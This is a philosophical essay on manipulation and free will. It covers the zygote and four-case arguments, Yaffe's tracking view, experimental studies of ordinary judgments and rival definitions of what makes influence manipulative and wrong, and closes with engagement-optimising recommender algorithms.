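Mele's zygote argument uses a single intervention. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. She creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will develop into Ernie and that Ernie will bring about the event. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote came about in the usual way. *Zygote Argument Remixed* quotes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

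1. Because of how his zygote came to exist, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between this and how any normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele himself does not accept the conclusion. Ernie is also a less useful example of preference change than Sally, because Diana did not change anything he already wanted. He is more like a child whose parents planned every influence on him, with no earlier point of view from which to object.

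### Hard-line and soft-line replies

A hard-line reply accepts that the manipulated agent is relevantly like an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, and concludes that the manipulated agent is responsible. Its best-known defender, Michael McKenna, admits in *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014) that the opposite judgment is attractive, but argues that compatibilists should resist it. He starts from the ordinary Plum, whom few people would excuse without a prior argument against free will, and works back towards the case in which neuroscientists manipulate him. *In Defense of the Four-Case Manipulation Argument for Hard Incompatibilism* (2011) describes McKenna's version as a six-case argument that aims at a stalemate. If the cases really are alike, Pereboom's confidence that the manipulated Plum is not responsible is no better a starting point than McKenna's confidence that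 the ordinary Plum is.

Frankfurt thought that another agent's role in shaping a person mattered only if the interference continued. In 1975 he imagined a devil who is also a neurologist. If the devil keeps adjusting his subject's mind, the subject is not free. But if the devil gives the subject a stable character and then rarely or never alters it, Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that the subject may act freely and be responsible.

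Pereboom and McKenna agree that Plum's responsibility doesn't depend on whether neuroscientists or an ordinary childhood made him selfish. Pereboom concludes that the childhood undermines his responsibility as much as the neuroscientists do, while McKenna denies that the neuroscientists undermine it any more than the childhood does. Anyone who thinks the cult reduced Elsa's agency more than an ordinary cause would have must therefore reject both positions and find a relevant difference between the two causes, as a soft-line reply tries to do.

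Several soft-line replies focus on the first case. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Ergo, 2025) argues that a directly manipulated Plum does not act intentionally. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds Plum responsible when the neuroscientists merely designed him at the start, but not when they intervene directly and immediately. Pereboom has since rewritten the first case so that the neuroscientists only make Plum's reasoning a little more selfish at one moment, which he compares to the effect of stubbing a toe or hearing that one's team has lost. This change makes it harder to deny that Plum acts, but also harder to feel sure that he isn't responsible.

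These replies may well succeed against Pereboom, but they don't show that it matters whether an agent caused the change. A faulty implant that altered Plum's brain at random moments would interfere with his reasoning just as directly as the neuroscientists do. De Marco and Cyr therefore separate bypassing views, which apply to Sally and Natalie alike, from manipulator-focused views, on which being subject to another agent's will matters in its own right.

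Robyn Repko Waller defends a view that focuses on the manipulator. On her account, a person deserves less blame or praise for an action if someone else effectively intended that action and intervened to bring it about, unless the person had arranged this. De Marco and Cyr object that the account would also reduce a man's responsibility for eating a Snickers when a friend suggests it because he has been cranky. Waller can reply that the friend reduces his responsibility only slightly, but her conditions do not explain why Diana reduces Ernie's responsibility more.

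Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias compare how reliably an action depends on its different causes. Suppose that just before Ernie acts, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets what he was about to do. His decision would then fail to produce the action. But Diana would have foreseen the text and made a different zygote, so the action depends more reliably on her decision than on his. Deery and Nahmias conclude that she is its causal source. In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser also rejects the argument's second premise, because Diana designed the zygote to interact with Ernie's circumstances so that he would act as she wanted.

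All these views imply that Natalie is more responsible than Sally, and their defenders often accept this. That is a serious problem if Natalie's old values deserved as much protection as Sally's. But bypassing views have the opposite problem, because they cannot explain why Ernie would be less responsible than Bernie. De Marco and Cyr think that every existing view has some counterintuitive result.

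### A manipulator who would try again

In *Indoctrination, Coercion and Freedom of Will* (2003), Gideon Yaffe argues that a manipulator can take away a person's chance to become different later, which a blind cause usually doesn't. He imagines a prisoner whom someone has kept in a dark room since early childhood, to make him so docile that he will never try to overthrow a certain monarch. Another man, Unlucky, undergoes the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune and turns out equally docile. But the captor would have intervened if the prisoner had started to become rebellious, whereas Unlucky would have become a different sort of person if he had started to change.

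Yaffe calls this tracking, and concludes that for the manipulated person "fewer lives are available". The captor tracks the prisoner's pattern of response to reasons, meaning which considerations he notices and how he acts on them. The captor corrects any departure from the intended pattern, which limits the prisoner more strictly than neutral causes would. The captor must also be able to make these corrections. In a variation, the monarch himself holds the prisoner and wants to prevent any rescue, but has too little control over his servants to do so. Yaffe thinks this monarch does not undermine the prisoner's freedom.

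Yaffe's argument fits the two versions of Elsa well. If the water made her love jazz, she might lose that love after a year of hearing mediocre jazz. If the cult did it and is still watching, it will notice her boredom and increase the dose. On the first morning, her love of jazz is as much her own in the cult case as in the water case, but she is less likely to lose it later. So Yaffe has identified a harm to her ability to revise her aims, not to her ownership of them.

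This also explains why his argument is less convincing about responsibility. De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally's psychologists could die as soon as they finished. They could then no longer correct her, but she seems no more responsible for the killing than if they had lived. A defender could say that sufficiently skilled manipulators do their tracking in advance, by planning for everything that might divert the victim. That may be true of Diana, but it is hardly true of a cult.

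Another of their objections uses a case of Frankfurt's. A neuroscientist secretly monitors Frank and will intervene if Frank is not about to make a certain choice. Frank makes the choice on his own, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Fewer lives are available to Frank too, but he still seems responsible for his choice. Yaffe could require that the manipulator actually intervene, as the manipulators in his own examples do.

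De Marco and Cyr test that amendment with a case in which Mac is driving to his next victim, carrying a machine that can rewrite people's values. He hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal strikes Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In one version, Mac has never thought about her. In the other, she was his intended victim, so when he sees what has happened he does nothing more. The amended theory seems to excuse Claudia only in the second version, although the same accident changed her in the same way in both. Her prospects did differ, because as Mac's target she would have lost her old values that evening even if the cup had not fallen, though it still seems odd to judge her responsibility by where Mac was going.

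Tracking is also not enough by itself to undermine freedom. A good mathematics teacher notices when a pupil starts using a mistaken method and corrects him. This leaves fewer lives full of arithmetical errors available to him, but nobody thinks it makes him less free. The natural reply is that the teacher makes him more responsive to reasons and stops correcting him once he can check his own work. But then it also matters where the tracking steers someone, and Yaffe needs to explain which directions are bad.

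### Careless surgeons and undirected algorithms

If tracking is what matters, a manipulator who doesn't track his victim should be no worse than a natural accident. De Marco and Cyr describe a novice neurosurgeon who wants to turn a sweet woman called Nelida into a killer and succeeds on his first attempt by pure luck. When he tries again on others, most of them die, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. If Nelida's operation had gone slightly differently, he could not have put her back on course. By Yaffe's standard, he therefore didn't track her, and what he did to her was no worse than the same change caused by accident.

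De Marco and Cyr count this against Yaffe, because Nelida seems no more responsible than Sally. But the verdict is partly right about agency. The surgeon does not control Nelida's future, so she is as free as Natalie to reconsider her new values, if she is able to. Yet someone destroyed her earlier values, as happened to Sally, and that loss does not depend on the surgeon's skill.

Tracking does not require a mind either. Yaffe describes a robotic tutor and allows that something can track a person's pattern of response to reasons without being able to form an intention. A recommender system could therefore limit Finley in the same way as a captor, even if nobody directs it towards any particular taste, provided it corrects Finley's departures.

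Whether it matters that a recommender system changed Finley's tastes depends on what the system optimises. Suppose it learns to maximise the time Finley spends watching. If Finley tires of jazz, it will switch to cookery or boxing clips. It therefore makes a life without much watching less available to Finley, but not a life without jazz. A system that optimised sales of jazz concert tickets would make a life without jazz less available, because it would respond to Finley's boredom with better jazz clips. A fixed playlist that happened to be full of jazz would not adjust to Finley's responses at all, however strongly it affected Finley's taste.

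Natural causes can also counteract a person's attempts to change. When a smoker goes without cigarettes, withdrawal makes them want to start again, though nobody intends this. Many manipulators react to attempts to change, while many natural causes do not, so people have a good practical reason to fear manipulators more. But the presence of an agent is only a rough sign that a person has lost control. Someone who wants to know how much control Finley has left should find out what would happen if Finley tried to stop.

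### A wrong done to the person

Manipulators may take away no more agency than accidents do, but they also wrong the person. A man whose wallet is stolen loses as much money as if it had fallen into a river, but he has a complaint against someone only if it was stolen. On this view, the cult and the leak do equal damage to Elsa's control over her tastes, but the cult has also used her mind for its own purposes, and it owes her an apology and perhaps compensation.

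The idea of domination adds detail to this view. Philip Pettit and other political philosophers say that a slave is unfree even if the master is kind and never interferes, because the master could interfere at will. Someone who can rewrite Elsa's preferences at will dominates her in this sense, even before changing any of them. Domination explains Frank's case better than a theory of responsibility does, because Frank can be responsible for his choice and still have a serious complaint that somebody had the power to reverse it.

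Whether domination is itself a loss of agency depends on how broadly one defines agency. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, argues that indoctrination damages a form of freedom he calls social autonomy, and that this also explains the more fanciful manipulation cases. If freedom includes a person's standing in relation to other people, then the cult reduced its victim's freedom in a way the leak did not. If agency is only the capacity to choose and act on one's aims, domination threatens it without necessarily reducing it. The choice of definition seems to make little practical difference, as long as nobody concludes that the victim must be less capable because they were wronged.

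This view is harder to apply to an undirected algorithm, because an algorithm cannot owe anyone an apology. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* proposes that manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained by an injustice, and that technology can therefore manipulate people by enabling injustice. On that account, a complaint about Finley's feed would have to identify the injustice, perhaps in how a company chose to run the system. Whether manipulation requires intent is a separate dispute about what the word means.

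### Experiments on ordinary judgment

Arguments about Plum and Ernie depend heavily on readers' reactions, so several researchers have measured how people without philosophical training react. Sripada asked 240 people to read about Bill, who hates a Mrs White and, after careful thought, kills her. In one version, an expert in indoctrination, Dr Z, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and secretly raised him to want her dead. In the other, a different family adopted Bill at the last minute, and he came to hate her by chance. In the first version, 36% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91% in the second.

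Participants also rated whether Bill had acted on false or limited information, and whether the killing reflected who he was deep down. In a statistical analysis, these two perceptions accounted for 82% of the story's effect on judgments of free will, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Sripada then gave 120 new participants the Dr Z story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had values that permitted killing her. This time 66% said he acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people object to the psychological damage they imagine manipulation doing, and would mostly accept that an undamaged Bill is free.

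The increase from 36% to 66% is good evidence for that conclusion, because it came from changing the story. The statistical analysis is weaker evidence, because two of the three questions about Bill's deep self mention Dr Z, and one asks whether Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Readers who knew that Dr Z had never carried out his plan could hardly agree with that. Their answers may therefore reflect whether there was a manipulator as much as whether Bill was damaged.

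Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, kept the pressure on the person constant and varied what somebody else intended. They told 78 people about a government that destroyed food stores, after which hungry workers raided a village and killed innocent people. Average blame for the workers was 5.32 if the government had caused the shortage by accident and 4.35 if it had planned the raid. Another 334 people read that the government had planned a raid on one particular village. They blamed the workers slightly less for attacking that village (3.89) than for attacking a different one (4.27).

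The government's secret plan does not seem to have left the workers with less control, since they faced the same hunger in each version. In a study with 300 participants and four different stories, people agreed much more that the other party had made the wrongdoers act when it had intended the result than when it had not (5.27 against 3.51), but they rated the causal influence of the situation about the same. They seem to have thought that the other party controlled the wrongdoers from a distance without putting more pressure on them. They may have had a rough version of Yaffe's insight that a plotter would have tried again, or they may simply have been mistaken.

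Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to isolate what matters about a manipulator. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people, using six stories. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over a table, killing a man. In the other version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman chooses to kill the man rather than be scalded. Participants rated the causal role, free will, responsibility and blame of the person in the businessman's position from 1 to 7, and the table gives the average of these ratings. That person does not intend the death in experiments 2 to 4, so only the differences within each row are comparable.

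| Experiment | What the first cause has in one version and lacks in the other | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything that makes it a full manipulator, including the drug | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| 2 | Being human | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Acting on purpose | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| 4 | Foreseeing what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| 5 | Intending what the second person does | 5.83 | 5.47 |
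| 6 | Also intending the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| 7 | Using a drug or similar means instead of changing the surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Experiments 2 to 4 found no reliable effect of the first cause on these ratings. Intentions had a modest effect, and bypassing the second person's normal reasoning had by far the largest. In the seventh experiment, the rating for free will alone fell from 5.23 to 2.78. Murray and Lombrozo also found that the second person's intentions often reduced the first person's responsibility, which cannot be an effect of manipulation. They suspect that the smaller effects come from a general tendency to hold people less responsible when others share their aims. Their explanation resembles Yaffe's argument that an agent who intends an outcome will usually find another way to achieve it, as Romeo would get around a wall between him and Juliet.

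None of the seven experiments included the most direct test, in which the same drug falls into the coffee by accident. De Marco and Cyr observe that the first experiment varies both the presence of a manipulator and the kind of change, because it compares a drug with a scalding. Murray and Lombrozo report an earlier study by Adam Feltz that comes closer. Feltz found that a brain tumour reduced judgments of a person's responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. He also found that judgments differed for each of Pereboom's four cases, although Pereboom thinks they should all receive the same verdict.

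The basic result has held up across these studies, including Murray and Lombrozo's first experiment, which replicated it. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, ran three further experiments in which a substantial number of people did not hold manipulated agents responsible. They conclude that ordinary thinking about responsibility is to some extent historical, although earlier research had suggested otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with Sripada's view that people care about present damage and not about where someone's basic values came from.

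Such findings can count against a philosopher's claim that everyone finds Plum unfree, and they can show which details of a story produce a reaction, but not whether the reaction is correct. If most people blamed the workers less because of a plan that made no difference to the workers, a philosopher could reasonably say that most people were wrong. The experiments also asked about blame for killings and other immoral acts, so they are a poor guide to Elsa's case. A reader might think that her love of jazz is equally her own whether it came from the cult or the water, that she is less free to lose it while the cult is watching, and that only the cult has wronged her. A single rating of responsibility would not distinguish between these judgments.

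## What makes an influence manipulative, and what is wrong with it

The cult, the brainwashers and Plum's neuroscientists practise global manipulation, which remakes most of a person's attitudes by extraordinary means. Ordinary manipulators, such as friends, relatives, salespeople and politicians, are mostly limited to talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. He has tried giving her reasons and is unwilling to use force. He could still charm her, exaggerate the benefits of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. People commonly call all of these manipulation, though charming someone and nagging them have little else in common.

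If manipulation is always wrong, it cannot include every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion. Otherwise, it would be wrong for Irving to influence Tonya by any means except argument, even by cheering her up. Anyone who keeps the broad definition must therefore accept that manipulation is not always wrong.

### Getting around a person's reason

Many philosophers have said that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without considering anything, if such advertisements worked as well as people believe. Irving's tactics are different, because Tonya thinks about what to do under each one. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, adds the case of a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. His plan depends on their reasoning,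 since they have to infer from his quotations that he is like them.

A more cautious version is that manipulation subverts reason by preventing it from working properly. Gorin describes a doctor whose patient, Ms Jackson, is ninety and wants every treatment that might extend her life. The doctor thinks one expensive treatment would be wasted on her. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her that 10% do not, and she decides that it is too risky. Both figures are true, and he has not frightened her so much that she can't think. But he has exploited an ordinary weakness, the tendency to react differently to the same fact when it is worded differently, and has led her to a decision that conflicts with what she cares about.

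Gorin thinks even this version fails. In his example, Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects calmly, accepts the arguments and kills himself. Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons.

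James is certainly wicked, but a reader could doubt that he is a manipulator, because a sincere atheist might have given Jacques the same arguments. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives a more ordinary and more convincing case. Anna tries to persuade Bob of her views on abortion. She leaves out some facts about fetal development because Bob would count them against her position, and she believes he would be mistaken to do so. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Bob still has a complaint, because he thinks she is telling him whatever she knows that might matter to him, and her method would fail if she told him about it. He would have no such complaint against a salesperson, whom he would expect to give only one side.

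Joseph Raz argued that coercion limits what a person can choose, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If this means that manipulation brings non-rational influences into someone's thinking, the definition is too broad. A graphic picture of the effects of smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, and people who dress up for an interview hope to make an impression that one day's clothes can hardly justify, but few people would call either manipulative. One could reply that emotional appeals are sometimes rational, but one would then have to say which of them are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

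### Hidden influence and trickery

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This definition fits the case of Ms Jackson's doctor well. It also explains why manipulation might threaten autonomy, since people can't scrutinise an influence they don't notice.

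Manipulation isn't always hidden, since nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, as when Shakespeare's Iago pretends to be Othello's friend while planning to destroy him. Yet a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. If manipulation had to be hidden, a platform could stop manipulating its users simply by explaining what it was doing to them. But announcing an intention to nag doesn't stop the nagging from being manipulative.

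In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery broader than lying. A manipulator tries to move three "levers", belief, desire and emotion, away from their ideal settings. Ideally, people believe what is true and attend to what is relevant, their desires match their beliefs about what they have most reason to do, and their emotions suit the situation. Iago makes Othello fall short of several of these ideals with hints and a misplaced handkerchief, without telling an outright lie. For Noggle, the manipulator's own ideals are the ones that count, much as a liar must say what he himself believes to be false. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. Anne Barnhill adds that manipulation typically makes people fall short of these ideals in ways that are not in their own interest.

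This account also covers some open tactics. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. When it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks to make her give his wishes more weight than they deserve. He isn't trying to deceive her about what he wants.

Peer pressure is harder to explain in this way. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Taylor, who hates drinking but lives cheaply in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. Taylor feels that he must join in to keep his room, and he may be right. His housemates can pressure him to drink without wanting him to have a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Barnhill's addition does not help, because it narrows a definition that already excludes Taylor's case.

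### Pressure, mistakes and turned agency

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote a history of informed consent in 1986, consider pressure of this sort manipulative in itself. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best, but takes it because refusing would be awkward and might spoil the relationship. The pressure is too weak to be coercion, which on one later account involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

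Iago, however, manipulates Othello into suspecting his wife without putting any pressure on him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that it is one way to manipulate people. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition accordingly allows for either deception or playing on a person's weakness. An either-or definition can cover all the cases, but it doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

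Noggle's 2025 book, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains both tactics as ways of getting people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief, emotion or other attitude, and pressure makes them act akratically, meaning against their own judgment about what is best. A father who buys his nagging child an ice cream just before dinner, while still thinking it a bad idea, acts akratically. Taylor may not be making a mistake at all. If a cheap room in an expensive city is worth some unpleasant evenings to him, then drinking with his housemates is a sensible choice between poor options. Noggle could say that the housemates have offered him terms instead of manipulating him. That is plausible if they told him the rules when he moved in, but much less so if they wear him down with jokes about how dull he is.

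On Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, a manipulator intentionally exploits the victim's ability to act for reasons so that she responds badly to the reasons she has, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo 2021) contrasts this with disabling the victim. A man who wants to stop a colleague from supporting an anti-discrimination policy could disable her by hitting her on the head, but that would not be manipulation. If he instead plays on her insecurity until she decides to oppose the policy, he manipulates her, because he uses her own deliberation against her. Tom Sawyer does the same to his friends when he pretends to be so enthusiastic about painting a fence that they decide to do it for him.

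This explains why the idea of bypassing reason seemed attractive but kept failing. Most manipulators are hostile to their victims' reasoning but also depend on it. Renzo still has to say which reasons matter. Given his beliefs, Jacques responded perfectly well to the reasons he had, and he responded badly only if there were better reasons that he failed to see.

Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation can't be defined in the usual way. In his 2025 book he treats it as a cluster concept, which applies to cases that sufficiently resemble the clearest examples. The resemblance depends on how apt it is to say that one person is operating another like a mechanism. This description is more apt when the influence exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has effects the person doesn't want, or differs from what people would expect in the situation. None of these features is necessary,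 and many come in degrees.

Cohen's view fits all the cases above, though partly because it has so many adjustable features that it is very hard to refute. Still, it probably describes how people use the word better than its rivals do. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out a moral drawback: if manipulative acts have no feature in common, no single moral reason can count against all of them. Cohen accepts this in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He argues that manipulation is not even wrong "pro tanto" (wrong to some extent, though perhaps justified overall), because neither deception nor exploitation nor disrespect for autonomy is present in every case.

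### When the target is a lasting preference

Almost all of these examples end in a single act, such as refusing a treatment, painting a fence or drinking a beer. This is partly because philosophers came to the subject through informed consent, elections and advertising, where they wanted to know whether a particular decision was valid. Single choices are also easier to assess. Ms Jackson's preferences stay the same throughout, so we can see that her choice doesn't fit them. Suppose the doctor had spent several weeks getting her to care less about living longer. Her refusal would then fit her preferences. She would have no false belief about the treatment, would not be acting against her own judgment, and would be responding correctly to the reasons her new preferences gave her.

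Renzo recognises the difference and limits his 2021 account because of it. He compares three cases from war. An army that uses human shields gives enemy soldiers a new reason not to shoot. An army that plants false information misleads the enemy about what their existing goals require. People who brainwash a child soldier implant new values and goals. Renzo doubts that these are all forms of one thing, and he analyses only the second, misleading people, so his account was not meant to cover what the cult did to Elsa.

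A few definitions of manipulation mention lasting attitudes. According to Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), the political theorist Alan Ware included changes to a person's "tastes, lifestyle, values" in his 1981 definition. Ware also required that the person not know or not understand how someone else was affecting her choices, so his definition, like other theories of hidden influence, has trouble explaining how open influence can be manipulative.

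Noggle's 1996 theory covers new desires as well as new beliefs. He retells a story in which students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. Noggle counts this as manipulation because the students gave Skinner a desire to move towards the door without giving him any belief that he had a reason to. If they had also brought him to believe sincerely that a hallway is the ideal place to teach, his desire would have agreed with his belief, and Noggle could have faulted only the new belief. If they had changed one of his basic values, about which there may be no fact to get wrong, it isn't clear that Noggle could have found any fault at all. Beth's case raises the same difficulty for the endorsement test, since a more thorough manipulator leaves the victim with less inner conflict.

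Raz's remark is more helpful here because it locates the fault in how a person forms preferences, not in the preferences themselves. But to say that someone has perverted this process, we need some idea of how it works without interference. Reasoning can't be the whole answer, since few people argue themselves into a taste. Daniel came to love jazz by listening to it for several weeks. The listening matters because it acquainted him with the music, so he would probably have found out if there had been nothing in it for him to enjoy. The cult's drugs, by contrast, might have made Elsa love anything the cult venerated.

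A definition of manipulation for lasting preferences should therefore depend on whether the process that formed the preference was sensitive to what the preferred thing is actually like. By this test, Finley's feed was not very manipulative if it played whole pieces of music. It was more manipulative if it showed only the thirty best seconds of each concert, or if Finley would have become equally attached to anything it repeated often enough.

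It should also consider the influence as a whole. Each clip in Finley's feed might be honest, harmless and easy to skip, so examining them one at a time would reveal nothing manipulative. The influence lies in which clips appear, in what order, and what never appears. Similarly, each of Anna's statements to Bob was unobjectionable, and the problem was what she chose to omit.

Finally, finding out about an influence does less to undo it when it has changed a preference. If Ms Jackson learns that 90% of patients survive, she can ask for the treatment right away, because what she wants hasn't changed. If Finley learns how the feed works, Finley may be annoyed but love jazz as much as before. So for lasting preferences, it matters more that people can notice an influence and stop it while it is happening, which is close to Ammann's criterion for legitimate change.

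### Whether the wrong is a loss of autonomy

The harm that manipulation often does can't be all that is wrong with it, since many people object even to manipulation that benefits its target. Showing that citizens are better off does not settle whether an official was right to steer them towards better choices. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons for thinking manipulation wrong. The Kantian reason is that it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfare reason is that manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake.

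In 2005 the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Her first argument is that manipulators usually need their victims to choose, so they have not taken the choice away. Renzo illustrates this with Bianca, who has overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb in a crowd and reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill him. Clint is innocent in every version of the case. In one, Al dislikes Clint and has faked the evidence. In another, Al sincerely believes that Clint is about to set off the bomb. In a third, nobody has told Bianca anything, and odd lighting has produced an optical illusion. Bianca deliberates equally well in all three, and if the lighting has not taken away her autonomy, it is hard to see how Al could do so with equally good evidence.

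Buss also argues that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation. Manipulation is everywhere in human life and is often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves, and may even require, a good deal of behaviour that people could fairly call manipulative.

Defenders of autonomy have answers to both arguments. They can say that autonomy includes the ability to achieve one's chosen aims, which false beliefs and pressure both reduce. Bianca wants to save innocent people and is about to kill one, so she has lost something important. But she loses just as much in the version with the odd lighting, so this answer doesn't explain what is special about Al. As for romance, they can say that the manipulation autonomous people would accept isn't the wrongful kind. Pretending for an evening not to be very interested is quite different from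 pretending for a year to want children.

Renzo accepts that Al leaves Bianca's agency as intact as the illusion does, but he still thinks that manipulation matters morally because it can affect whom a defender of Clint may harm. He argues that Al's liability can pre-empt Bianca's, so that in some cases only Al is liable to defensive harm, even though Bianca is the attacker. If he is right, a manipulator can change what other people may do to his victim without making her any less autonomous.

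Buss's first argument is much weaker when someone has changed a preference. Bianca acts on her own values and is mistaken about the facts. Beth also makes her own choice when she stays late at the office, but she bases it on values that the dean picked for her. Her choice shows that she still has agency, but not that she is governing herself, unless one already accepts something like Frankfurt's view that the origin of her values is irrelevant.

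A different problem arises when manipulation protects a decision the person has already made. Suppose Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, and most people would think he acted rightly on balance. Yet it would have been better to find an honest way to help her, which suggests that the manipulation was still wrong to some extent.

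A defender of the autonomy view could deny that what Irving did was wrong, or she could say that it reduced Tonya's autonomy for one evening but increased it over her life. The second reply is plausible in Tonya's case but rather dangerous in general, because it depends on knowing which of a person's decisions is the autonomous one. Her partner might also believe that he was bringing her back to her deepest commitment.

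Renzo's 2025 theory explains the remaining cases more neatly. When Irving manipulates Tonya to advance her own goal, he still imposes that goal on her, because he doesn't treat her as free to decide whether to pursue it. A hypnotist who rids a smoker of an unwanted craving without asking does the same, because that decision belonged to the smoker.

In a 2023 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Sophie Gibert takes the more radical view that manipulation is never wrong in itself. When it is wrong, it is always because it infringes some other right. On this view, a swindler who charms a widow out of her savings wrongs her by taking her property without valid consent. Gibert supports her view with examples from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people manipulate each other and seem to do nothing wrong.

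Parmer (2025), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that people dispute whether such tactics are acceptable even in competition. If they are, he adds, the conventions of competition could explain why. Poker players, for instance, accept each other's bluffs because the game would be pointless without them. Manipulation could then still be wrong by default, with exceptions where people have good reason to allow it. Marcia Baron had already defended a similar position, on which there is always a presumption against manipulation, but some circumstances cancel it and others outweigh it. The presumption may be outweighed, for example, when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

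Gibert's view works best for single choices, because the victim often hands over something she had a right to, such as money or consent to surgery. Someone whose preferences change may hand over nothing. The cult violated Elsa's rights over her body when it drugged her, but suppose it had only flattered her and kept her too busy to see her friends. Gibert would need to name a right that this infringed. A right not to have one's preferences changed in such ways looks like a right against manipulation, so her theory would no longer explain the wrong of manipulation in terms of anything else. She could instead conclude that this gentler cult did nothing wrong, but most people who heard how it had worked on Elsa would disagree.

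### Algorithms that nobody told to manipulate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a platform's users and keeps whatever raises engagement. Suppose it tests two notifications on people like Finley. One announces a new recording by a pianist they follow, and 10% of them open it. The other warns that they are about to lose a forty-day listening streak, and 14% open it, so the algorithm keeps the warning. If an employee had written the warning to make users anxious, many people would call it manipulative. But the algorithm has no concept of anxiety, and the company may have programmed it only to increase engagement.

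In ordinary speech, manipulation seems to require intent. Baron points out that it would be strange to apologise for having manipulated someone without meaning to or realising it. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two versions of the requirement. The general one is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions. The more specific one is that the manipulator must have an intention with a particular content, such as making someone's beliefs fall short of an ideal.

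The specific requirement is too strong even for human beings. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks don't give her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be the point, though Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Small children can also be manipulative before they can make complicated plans. Baron herself thinks it is enough that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how, even if the manipulator isn't aware of this aim.

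One way to deal with the algorithm is to say that manipulation needs no intent. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* reaches this conclusion by analysing what it takes to be manipulated instead of what it takes to manipulate. This suits Finley's case, because Finley feels the same anxiety whoever or whatever chose the warning. The paper also requires that an injustice explain the behaviour. Without this requirement, a hot afternoon that leads people to buy ice cream would count as manipulating them, because it influences them without giving them reasons.

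The opposite answer is that manipulation does need intent, so the algorithm is only a tool and what matters is what the company intended. If it intended only to increase engagement, and nobody there thought about anxiety, then nobody manipulated Finley. Companies could then escape the charge by using software to find tactics that their employees would be ashamed to write, which seems a good reason to reject this answer.

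Other philosophers say that technology manipulates people in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". This fits both the feeling that something has manipulated Finley and the feeling that software can't really do so. But it mostly settles which words to use, and leaves open whether manipulation in the looser sense is wrong and who is to blame for it.

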